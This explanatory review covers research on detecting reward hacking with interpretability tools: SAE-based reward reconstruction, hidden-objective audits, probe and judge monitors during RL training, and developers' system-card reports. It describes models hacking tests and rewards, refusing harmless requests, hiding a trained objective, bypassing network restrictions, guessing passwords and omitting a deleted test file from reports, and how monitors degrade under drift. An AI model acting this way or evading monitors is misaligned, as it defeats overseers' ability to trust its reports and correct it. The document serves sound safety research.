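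Here x is the prompt, τ the response, π₀ the original policy and π the trained one. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between them. If training made a response four times as likely, its reward is log 4 (about 1.39) higher than that of a response whose probability did not change.

Beigi and colleagues do not calculate these probabilities. They show a separate network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to give the highest score to the trained model's response. The probability that it assigns to response i is

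exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The Z(x) and π₀ terms cancel, which makes the training practical. The method needs only samples from the two models, not the original reward or the training logs.

The next step applies an SAE to this new reward network, so the features again come from outside the policy. The network's last layer is linear, which means that the score is approximately a sum of separate contributions:

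R(x, τ) ≈ c + Σᵢ ωᵢfᵢ(x, τ)

where c is a constant, fᵢ is the activity of feature i and ωᵢ is how much that feature raises or lowers the reward. Beigi and colleagues then calculate each feature's average contribution on a set of known hacks, H̄ᵢ, and compare it with its usual contribution:

Hᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over ordinary responses. The method flags a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. Suppose a feature for repeating the question usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.8 on hacked responses. Its score is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for useful advice might add 1.5 on hacked responses, but if it usually adds 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is only 0.2.

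The reconstruction worked fairly well in tests where Beigi and colleagues knew the true reward. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Both rewards scored the same response higher in 84 to 88 percent of pairs. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 46 and 49 percent of comparisons with the original policies, where 50 percent would mean they were equally good.

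Beigi and colleagues scored each response for hacking by adding up the contributions of its flagged features. The table shows the chance that a hacked response scored higher than a normal one, where random guessing would give 0.5.

| Hack | Original reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation of a known reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Needlessly long answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
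| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

IR³ did best on all three, although its lead was smallest for long answers, where measuring length already worked quite well. Beigi and colleagues also claim precision above 90 percent, but their detection table does not include precision.

The largest gain was on the synthetic hack, and the other two are well-known faults that researchers can already recognise. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of a hack before it can flag any features, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use for unanticipated hacks. They apply it only after training. A developer could in principle compare the original model with any checkpoint, but would have to collect new responses and train a new reward network each time. Retraining against the flagged features reduced all three hacks, though penalising a detected hack can teach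 a model to hide it.

The reconstructed reward also covers every behaviour that became more likely during training, whatever the reason. For example, Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy agent wrote more duplicate diary entries after training, although the real reward gave no credit for them. If they applied IR³ to this agent, it would probably assign those entries a positive reward. IR³ could therefore help find side effects of training, but it can't establish which behaviours the developers rewarded.

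### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

People can also use SAEs to investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of this. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to admit this aim.

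Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams with access to its training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had no access, did not. The decisive step was finding the few documents about reward-model biases, because a team could then read the full list of biases or ask the model about it. Training data may not contain documents that explain real reward hacks.

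The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features until it found one linked to the documents. Although this seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding, access to the model's internals wasn't necessary. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving.

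The SAE had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from an odd response. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. Turning these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and a behaviour. The Diplomacy study could not have produced such evidence, because changing Gemma's features would not have affected the policy.

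Automated agents can now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent also found the hidden goal in an auditing challenge that human teams had attempted earlier.

A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to SAEs. The researchers trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and taught them not to confess. An investigator agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied passages for the target model to continue. SAEs gave little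 benefit on any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without improving the agent's success. In some cases the agent rarely used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The SAE tool also showed only features active on 50 general-purpose prompts. *AuditBench* did not test the approach used in the omelette example, where the researchers already had a suspicious response and examined the features behind it.

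## Experiments that use detectors during training

Developers can use a reward-hacking detector to discourage hacking, either by lowering the reward for flagged responses or by leaving those responses out of training. Hacks that the detector misses keep their high reward and become more common, so a detector that was accurate on old transcripts may become much less accurate on new ones.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem in 670 training runs. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and repeated each condition with ten seeds. The model answered without writing its reasoning first, so the monitors could assess only its answers.

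### Three tasks with flawed rewards

In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for passing a problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The prompt named the function that ran the tests. If the model defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests, and the model could pass without solving the problem.

In the medical task, each patient's question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third task, the model wrote short biographies. The reward combined scores for detail, accuracy and quality but counted detail twice, and the model learned to invent facts. Without a monitor, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 during training, while the share of claims that the fact-checker could confirm fell from 23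 to 11 percent.

Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe on the policy's activations. For the coding task, they trained this probe on examples of deception from other datasets. The other was a judge, a much larger Qwen3 model that read each response alongside a general description of reward hacking. They chose thresholds intended to flag 5 percent of honest responses. On test examples from the coding task, the probe flagged 9.6 percent of honest responses and caught 51 percent of hacks, while the judge flagged 3.5 percent of honest responses and caught 67 percent of hacks.

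They first subtracted 3 points from every flagged coding response. They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers fell below half their original rate. Most runs still counted as hacking with either monitor.

### Random and correlated errors

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 percent by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 90 and 70 percent monitors suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned about coding at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

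Expected reward explains part of this. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and the 90 percent monitor removes 3 of them nine times in ten:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time by the stage at which hacking usually takes off, and the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of honest attempts:

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward, but this depends on how hard the problems are. At the model's starting success rate of 20 percent on these problems, both strategies earn 0.8. At 49 percent, its starting rate on an easier set, an honest attempt earns 1.67. Easier problems also reduced hacking even without a monitor. In the experiments, 60 percent of runs on the easier set learned to hack, compared with all runs on the standard set.

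With the 70 percent monitor, however, a hack earns 1.4 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.65. Average accuracy therefore can't fully explain why this monitor compared so well with the real ones; the pattern of errors also matters.

Suppose hacks come in ten equally common kinds, and a monitor catches every hack of nine kinds but none of the tenth. At first it catches 90 percent of hacks, like the simulated monitor, but a hack of the tenth kind always earns the full 3.5 points. The policy therefore shifts towards the tenth kind, and the monitor catches fewer and fewer hacks. When errors are random, no kind of hack is safer than another, so the policy can't learn to avoid detection by switching kinds.

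A judge's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work during training. On the coding test, the original judge was right 85.7 percent of the time and another model, GLM 5.1, was right 85.2 percent of the time. But policies trained with the original judge solved only 12.7 percent of new problems, compared with 19.4 percent for those trained with GLM 5.1.

Different judges also tended to make the same mistakes. In three of the runs, the original judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. Wong and colleagues gave the responses to three judges that were not used in training, and these judges' accuracy had fallen by 30 to 34 percent. A second judge held in reserve may therefore protect much less than its accuracy suggests.

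### Representation drift

A probe can also fail because training changes the activations it reads. Wong and colleagues measure this as representation drift:

drift = p(h′(y)) − p(h(y))

Here y is a response, h(y) and h′(y) are the activations of the original and trained models as they process it, and p is the probe's score, between 0 and 1. Both models process the same text, so any difference in score comes from the change in the model. If a hack scores 0.7 with the original model and 0.4 with the trained one, the drift is −0.3. The coding probe, which had a threshold of 0.48, would no longer flag that hack.

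When the coding probe supplied the penalty, the policy first exploited errors that the probe already made. Drift followed once hacking was common, and averaged −0.24. This is notable because the probe affected training only through the reward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which a penalty c, calculated from the policy's own activations, can change the policy:

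∇E[c] = E[c ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇c]

The first term makes penalised responses less likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same response receives a smaller penalty. A penalty that enters only through the reward has no second term, so training does not directly push the activations towards a lower score, although they still change as the policy's parameters change. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable under this kind of penalty, but Wong and colleagues' results show that this does not always hold.

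Wong and colleagues then built a more specific probe from hacks in three unmonitored coding runs. It was 93.5 percent accurate on test examples. They used it as a penalty when they repeated those three runs and in seven more runs with new seeds, which mainly determined the order of the problems.

| | The three original seeds | Seven new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Suppressed | Suppressed |
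| Average drift | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

Ordinary policy churn would affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the training problems were also used to build the probe, so the probe may have performed better than it would on unfamiliar problems.

A developer who tested this probe only by repeating the original runs would have found neither hacking nor drift, and might have trusted it in every later run. On new seeds, the probe's scores drifted while the hacking rate stayed low, so a developer who checked only the hacking rate would still have missed the drift.

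In another run, Wong and colleagues gave the original coding probe a low threshold, and at first it flagged about 60 percent of responses. The policy never hacked, so all of these were false alarms. By the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing, but the share of known hacks from other runs that it caught had also fallen, from 89 to 48 percent. If the policy had begun to hack at that point, the probe would probably have missed about half the cases.

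Validating a probe requires both a fixed set of known hacks and training runs with new random seeds. The developer can pass the hacks through the policy at each checkpoint to check whether the probe still detects them, even if the current run contains no hacking.

### Penalising responses or dropping them

Developers can drop a flagged response instead of penalising it. GRPO then leaves it out when comparing responses to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from its reward. In the coding task, dropping responses flagged by a probe eliminated drift, but in some runs the policy still hacked by exploiting errors that the probe had from the start. Dropping responses flagged by judges gave no benefit.

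Dropping flagged responses from training can fail even when the detector is perfect. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack from training, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excluded responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. These responses stayed in training and earned full reward, so the policy kept learning to replace the tests. A broader definition, or a threshold low enough to flag these responses, would have removed more of them.

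Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but also tended to produce more drift. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. This ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with hacking and −0.24 with drift, where a more negative drift is worse. The strongest penalty they tried grew with the probe's score and could reach 6 points, twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40 percent of runs with this penalty, the policy largely stopped solving problems.

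*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same three researchers, had favoured penalties, using three seeds per condition. With a probe trained on hacks from the coding task, none of the three penalised runs hacked, but one of the three runs that dropped responses did. The probe penalty also did better than a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy, which failed in one run of three. Dropping responses, however, harmed coding performance slightly less than a penalty from an equally accurate monitor.

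The later study is stronger evidence because it used more seeds and trained for twice as long. The benchmark measured monitors' accuracy on each run's own responses, so a run without hacks could have hidden the kind of drift the later study found. It also reported that conclusions from a single run would often have been wrong.

Developers can sometimes remove hacks from the training data before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a Qwen2.5 model that had first learned from worked examples, some of which contained hacks. Removing the examples with hacks kept hacking near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. Penalties during training also reduced hacking, from 38 to 15 percent on a separate coding test. Filtering only has to be done once, but it can't remove a hack that the policy discovers later, as Qwen3-4B did in the coding task.

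### Results in the medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to improve the monitors in the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They switched to a more capable judge, and dropped responses the probes flagged instead of penalising them. The last column of the table gives the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with no monitor.

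| Task | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

Both improved medical monitors brought hacking down to the level of models trained without the flaw in the reward. The judge did this without reducing performance, and the probe reduced it by only 1.2 points. The probe's result is surprising because in tests it scored a hack above an honest response only 65 percent of the time, and at the lower threshold it flagged 48 percent of honest responses. Losing many honest responses evidently did little harm in this task.

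The biography probe was less useful. It caught 68 percent of hallucinated biographies in tests, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during training. Using easier examples and dropping responses also made its results slightly worse. The judge stopped the hacking, but only with both the lower threshold and the more capable model. Even then, the fact-checker could confirm only 32 percent of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49 percent for models trained without the double weight on detail.

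These results may overstate what a developer could achieve against an unknown hack, because Wong and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using labelled examples from the same tasks.

### Should interpretability tools affect the reward?

Some AI safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) disagrees but sets out what he considers their strongest argument. Developers could train a model on its behaviour alone and keep interpretability tools as an independent test, for example of whether it is lying. If a probe has shaped the reward, a good score from that probe is weaker evidence, because the developer can't easily tell whether the bad behaviour has gone or the probe has stopped detecting it.

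Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are more fragile than behavioural ones. Internals might also reveal things that outputs do not, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In his view, a probe only has to make evasion harder to learn than the intended behaviour, because training tends to find the easiest way to earn reward. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the independent test that critics want to protect.

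In the comments on Nanda's post, one critic worried that laboratories might adopt a useful method unless somebody proves that it damages detection. The critic thought laboratories should first have to show that it does not. Nanda regards such damage as a reason for more research, and thinks that training frontier models this way would be too difficult for laboratories to adopt soon.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Nanda's position. Prasad and colleagues used probes to teach a Gemma 3 model to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes were trained to imitate a much more expensive fact-checker, and using them cut the estimated cost of calculating rewards over 300 steps from about $344,000 to $3,800. To make evasion harder, they fed the policy's answers to a frozen copy of the original model and ran the probes on that copy. Drift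 in the policy's own activations could not affect the reward, so the policy could increase its reward only by changing its text.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but only 10 points came from changes in the policy's ordinary answers. The other 48 came from using probes to flag doubtful claims after training and having the model correct them. The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained policy's activations, although Prasad and colleagues checked this on only one seed. The same fact-checking system supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so errors the probes learned from it might not have shown up in the results.

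*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) applied more direct pressure by passing gradients through the probes during fine-tuning. When the probes stayed fixed, their scores improved but the model kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probes after every step worked much better. In one experiment, a Qwen3 model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

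This is evidence against one of Nanda's own concerns, that repeatedly retraining a probe would teach a model to represent concepts in ways no probe could read. But Libon and colleagues did not reward the model for a task it could complete by cheating. In the coding task, the policy had a strong incentive to keep hacking, so it had more to gain from evading detection. Libon and colleagues' method also gave the model little guidance about what to do instead. After training against harmfulness probes, the model rarely refused harmful requests outright and often produced disrupted text.

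Fel and colleagues found that newly fitted linear probes recovered most of the concepts the team had trained against, including reward hacking in cases where the original probe had deteriorated. This suggests that the information often survives even when one probe can no longer detect it, but fitting a new probe still requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Fel's and Prasad's groups both work at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose interest in this kind of training has drawn criticism.

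A developer who uses one detector in the reward can keep another out of it, ideally one of a very different kind, because the judges shared many mistakes.

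## Reports from developers' own training runs

Wong and colleagues tested detectors on small models whose hacks they already understood. A company that trains a large commercial model has far more transcripts and may not know what to look for. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its new Claude models, describe how it used SAEs and probes on its own training runs.

Anthropic never used the detectors' scores as a direct training signal for the models it described in April and June 2026, but it sometimes fixed training problems that the detectors revealed. Fixing problems this way puts much less optimization pressure on a detector than a penalty based on its scores would, but it still removes the problems that the detector can find and leaves the others.

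### Flagging transcripts with SAE features

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the first time the company monitored activations in training transcripts at this scale. Anthropic took one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

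Anthropic listed concepts to watch for, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of being evaluated. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples for these concepts and used the pairs to identify matching features. Researchers added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

During post-training, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, which shows how strongly the feature usually activates. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. It discarded clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as when the model was reading about deception or writing a story that involved it. The pipeline then picked out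 notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst clusters.

In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored and found files containing the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

Another episode revealed a bug in the training environment that had left the model without a tool for deleting files. The task required it to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label describes the kind of text that usually activates the feature and is not evidence that the model felt guilty. The workaround was a valid solution, so a check of the result alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to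 ignore restrictions that it represents internally as moral ones.

### Why the number of flags is not a rate

If new transcripts resemble the calibration set, a 99th-percentile threshold flags about 1 percent of them for each feature, no matter how common the behaviour is. The number of flags therefore can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

Anthropic separately estimated how often some unwanted behaviours occurred by having Claude Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour. In about 0.05 percent of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01 percent of episodes. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, it found other ways to gain access that the environment had blocked.

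The table applies a 1 percent threshold to an imaginary sample of 300,000 transcripts. Anthropic reported the first two rates, for successful downloads and for gaining blocked access, and the third is invented. Each row assumes the best possible detector, which always ranks transcripts with the behaviour above those without it.

| True rate | Transcripts with the behaviour | Transcripts flagged | Flags that are correct | Cases missed |
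|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.2% | 600 | 3,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 12,000 |

Nearly all the flags for rare behaviours are false alarms, so the later filtering matters as much as the feature. When a behaviour is common, the threshold misses most cases even if the feature works perfectly.

The share of flagged transcripts can rise above 1 percent if training changes how strongly a feature responds. A rise might mean that the behaviour has become more common, but longer transcripts also raise the share because they give the feature more chances to reach a high value. A feature that crosses the threshold by accident on one token in a million would flag about 1 percent of transcripts with 10,000 tokens and nearly 5 percent of those with 50,000. Monitoring many features also adds flags. With 20 independent features, each flagging 1 percent of ordinary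 transcripts, about 18 percent of those transcripts would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Using the maximum activation helps detect brief behaviours. A model may need only a few tokens to open an answer file, and an average over a long transcript would hide that activity. But a single stray activation can also raise the maximum, and the maximum does not show whether suspicious behaviour occurred once or repeatedly throughout the episode.

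Nobody knows how many hacks a production run contains, so Anthropic can't count the ones its features missed. It could partly check by counting how many of the successful downloads revealed by the summaries had also been flagged by the SAE features. This would measure misses only among hacks obvious enough to appear in a summary. Planting known hacks in a separate run, as Wang and colleagues did, would give a better estimate.

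### Features that change during training

An SAE trained on one checkpoint may describe later ones less accurately, because activations drift during training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain a change in behaviour by which features had become more or less active. In some cases a simple text search of the training data worked better, because it found examples that had directly reinforced the behaviour.

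A highly active feature also may not promote the behaviour in its label. Anthropic tested this on a coding session in which an early version of Mythos Preview had searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Researchers strengthened or weakened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" and let the model continue from the same point. Weakening the feature reduced the credential search because the model approached the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A monitor that flagged high values of this feature could therefore flag some episodes where the model was about to refuse.

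### Turning activations into sentences

An SAE can represent only the concepts it has learned, and someone has to interpret its features. Anthropic therefore also used an activation verbaliser, a language model that writes a short description of the activation at a single token.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train a verbaliser when nobody knows the correct descriptions. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z. A second language model, the reconstructor R, then tries to rebuild h from the text alone. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and training minimises the average of

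‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of this error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so part of each activation was missing from the rebuilt copy. An activation may therefore contain information about deception that its description does not mention.

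The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. The verbaliser still invents details. For example, it might name a king whom a passage about a dynasty never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so repeated claims are not independent confirmation.

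Researchers can check a description's claims about the passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model believes this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. References to being tested were more common in the verbaliser's output on evaluations than on real use, and they became less common after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. These results support using the descriptions to compare groups of transcripts, but they don't establish that any single description is correct.

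The paper also describes a case in which the descriptions led researchers to a cause they could verify. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

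### Awareness of being graded

In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, and it deleted the file containing that test. It wrote that removing a file "is different" from modifying one, then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10 percent of tokens. Just after the deletion, the descriptions included "grading will check this" and a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. An SAE feature related to knowingly breaking rules was also active. Anthropic found no SAE feature for graders and suspects its SAE was too small to have learned one. The prompt had said that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so information about grading in the activations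 is not surprising. Anthropic did not test whether this information affected what the model did.

Anthropic calls this unverbalised grader awareness and later measured how common it was. Its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. The grading study used another version of the model, which differed from the released one in important ways. Researchers divided coding environments by whether they had a high or low risk of "grader hacking", in which a policy exploits a language-model judge to earn more reward.

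They chose 50 random tokens from the model's text in each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and had Claude look for references to grading in the NLA's descriptions. Claude then read these descriptions alongside the nearby text and summaries of the task and transcript, and judged whether the model's awareness of grading was real and unspoken. It classified each case as nominal if the model only represented that a grader existed, or exploitative if it represented how to satisfy one.

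Both kinds were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. The card shows the rates in a chart but does not state them in its text. A summary by Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor, puts them at about 24 percent of episodes in high-risk coding environments, with 6 percent exploitative. These figures are therefore less certain than the difference between the two groups, and they do not apply to all of training.

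A random sample of 50 tokens is enough to find awareness that persists through an episode. If 10 percent of tokens show it, as in the deleted-test episode, the sample will miss it only about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰), but this rises to about 61 percent if only 1 percent of tokens do. The verbaliser may also invent references to a grader. If it did so on 1 percent of tokens, about 39 percent of transcripts would contain at least one false reference, which the second reading would have to reject. Comparison with the low-risk environments helps, because invented references should appear at similar rates in both groups unless something in the high-risk tasks makes them more likely.

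Anthropic also compared the NLA results with probes. Researchers recorded the activations for a sentence saying that the assistant was writing code, and for versions that added that it was in training or that a judge would grade its style. The difference between the original sentence and each version gave a direction in the network's activations. In the high-risk environments, transcripts that the NLA method classified as grader-aware matched these directions more closely than other transcripts did. Anthropic tried to make the same measurement with SAEs but could not, either because the SAEs lacked the right features or because its method of interpreting them was inadequate.

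In the high-risk environments, awareness increased during training. A monitor that searched only the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also flagged more episodes as training progressed, though far fewer than the NLA did. A reader can check written reasoning directly against the transcript, but it reveals only what the model writes down.

### What the awareness affected

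To find out whether awareness of grading changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the grading directions while the model worked on high-risk coding tasks. The model was then less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of its reward that came from graded behaviour also fell. Its approach to the coding problems mostly stayed the same, and the researchers saw no serious misbehaviour emerge.

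The researchers changed the activations directly, so this is stronger evidence than the correlations. The result suggests that training rewarded some habits of presentation partly through the model's representations of a grader. Those representations were much less common in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model, so habits learned in training may not fully carry over to ordinary work.

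Awareness was only part of the cause, however. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less frequent and reward fell, but awareness fell only modestly. The study also did not settle whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its instructions in general. Anthropic notes that researchers could test this directly by strengthening the grading directions and checking for more exploitative behaviour.

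### Changes in later reports

Between April and June, Anthropic went from checking periodic samples to running probes on every transcript during most of post-training. It also told a Claude-based investigator with access to an NLA to look for places where the NLA's descriptions did not match the model's stated reasoning.

Partly by luck, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding transcript in which the model had found the finished solution in the project's version history. The task did not prohibit using the solution, but the model's final report did not mention it. The verbaliser's output described reasoning that had to look like good engineering and not like matching the grader. Developers can't assume that the probe named after a fault will be the one that detects it.

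Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the investigator started with transcripts, mostly from an early checkpoint, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Used this way, an NLA can add information about a suspicious episode, but it can't find a hack in a transcript that looked normal.

The information the NLA adds can still be useful. In an expense-auditing task, the model identified two overlapping rules that would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the doubled total without the note. The verbaliser produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient" at the tokens where the model discussed the charges. The mismatch between the plan and the answer was visible in the text, and the NLA output added a possible reason for it.

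Anthropic also had Claude summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest problem was that the model gave confident answers its reasoning did not support. In one visual puzzle, it guessed the answer because the problem looked familiar, then told the user it had worked out how the shape folded. Anthropic found this pattern by reading what the model wrote, without using its activations.

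Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also measured grader awareness in written text. Claude Opus 4.8 read training transcripts and counted references to a grader only when the prompt had not mentioned grading. Most of the longer episodes in agentic coding, where the model uses tools over many steps, contained such references at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed fairly constant. In environments meant to teach good conduct, the rate was around 5 percent at the end of training.

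These results are compatible with the rise that Anthropic reported in June, because the two studies used different models and environments, and the September study counted any written reasoning about an unmentioned grader. The results also show that awareness of grading sometimes appears in a model's written reasoning, so a developer should search that text before concluding that only an NLA could reveal it.

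Behaviour also revealed the most serious training fault in the September report, which researchers noticed through manual review early in the run. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and training rewarded guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. In a new test without the flaw that had encouraged guessing, every Claude model they tried guessed passwords in every attempt. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it, and Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future runs.

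Earlier checks had missed these flaws partly because Anthropic had tested the environments with less capable models that could not find the hacks. An interpretability tool might have flagged the password guessing too, but Anthropic could correct it without one because the actions were visible in the transcripts.

### Who selects the evidence

Anthropic chose which episodes to publish, and several of the most striking come from early checkpoints. These episodes show that the tools can find real problems, but not how often an alarming description was wrong. Claude models also sorted the transcripts and judged many of the descriptions. The judges that Wong and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes, and the same could be true of a Claude model reviewing another Claude model's transcripts.

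For the July and September reports, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft with the company's internal discussions. In September, Mythos 5 found the draft accurate and wrote that its reservations were about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft described one incident from outside testing in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe those two. Such a review can catch omissions, but the developer's own model writes it.

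*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review by Simula, compares the June report with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are. The reviewers did not set out to evaluate the models directly, so their analysis is not independent evidence that the probes or NLA descriptions were right.

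Outside researchers could judge the tools better if developers published four counts for each probe or feature: how many transcripts it scored, how many it flagged, how many flagged transcripts people read, and how many of those contained the behaviour. Developers could also roughly estimate how many cases a tool missed by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The sample would have to be very large for a behaviour as rare as the successful downloads, which occurred in one episode in 10,000. If reviewers read 30,000 unflagged transcripts and found no cases, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate among unflagged transcripts was below one in 10,000, provided they didn't overlook any cases.
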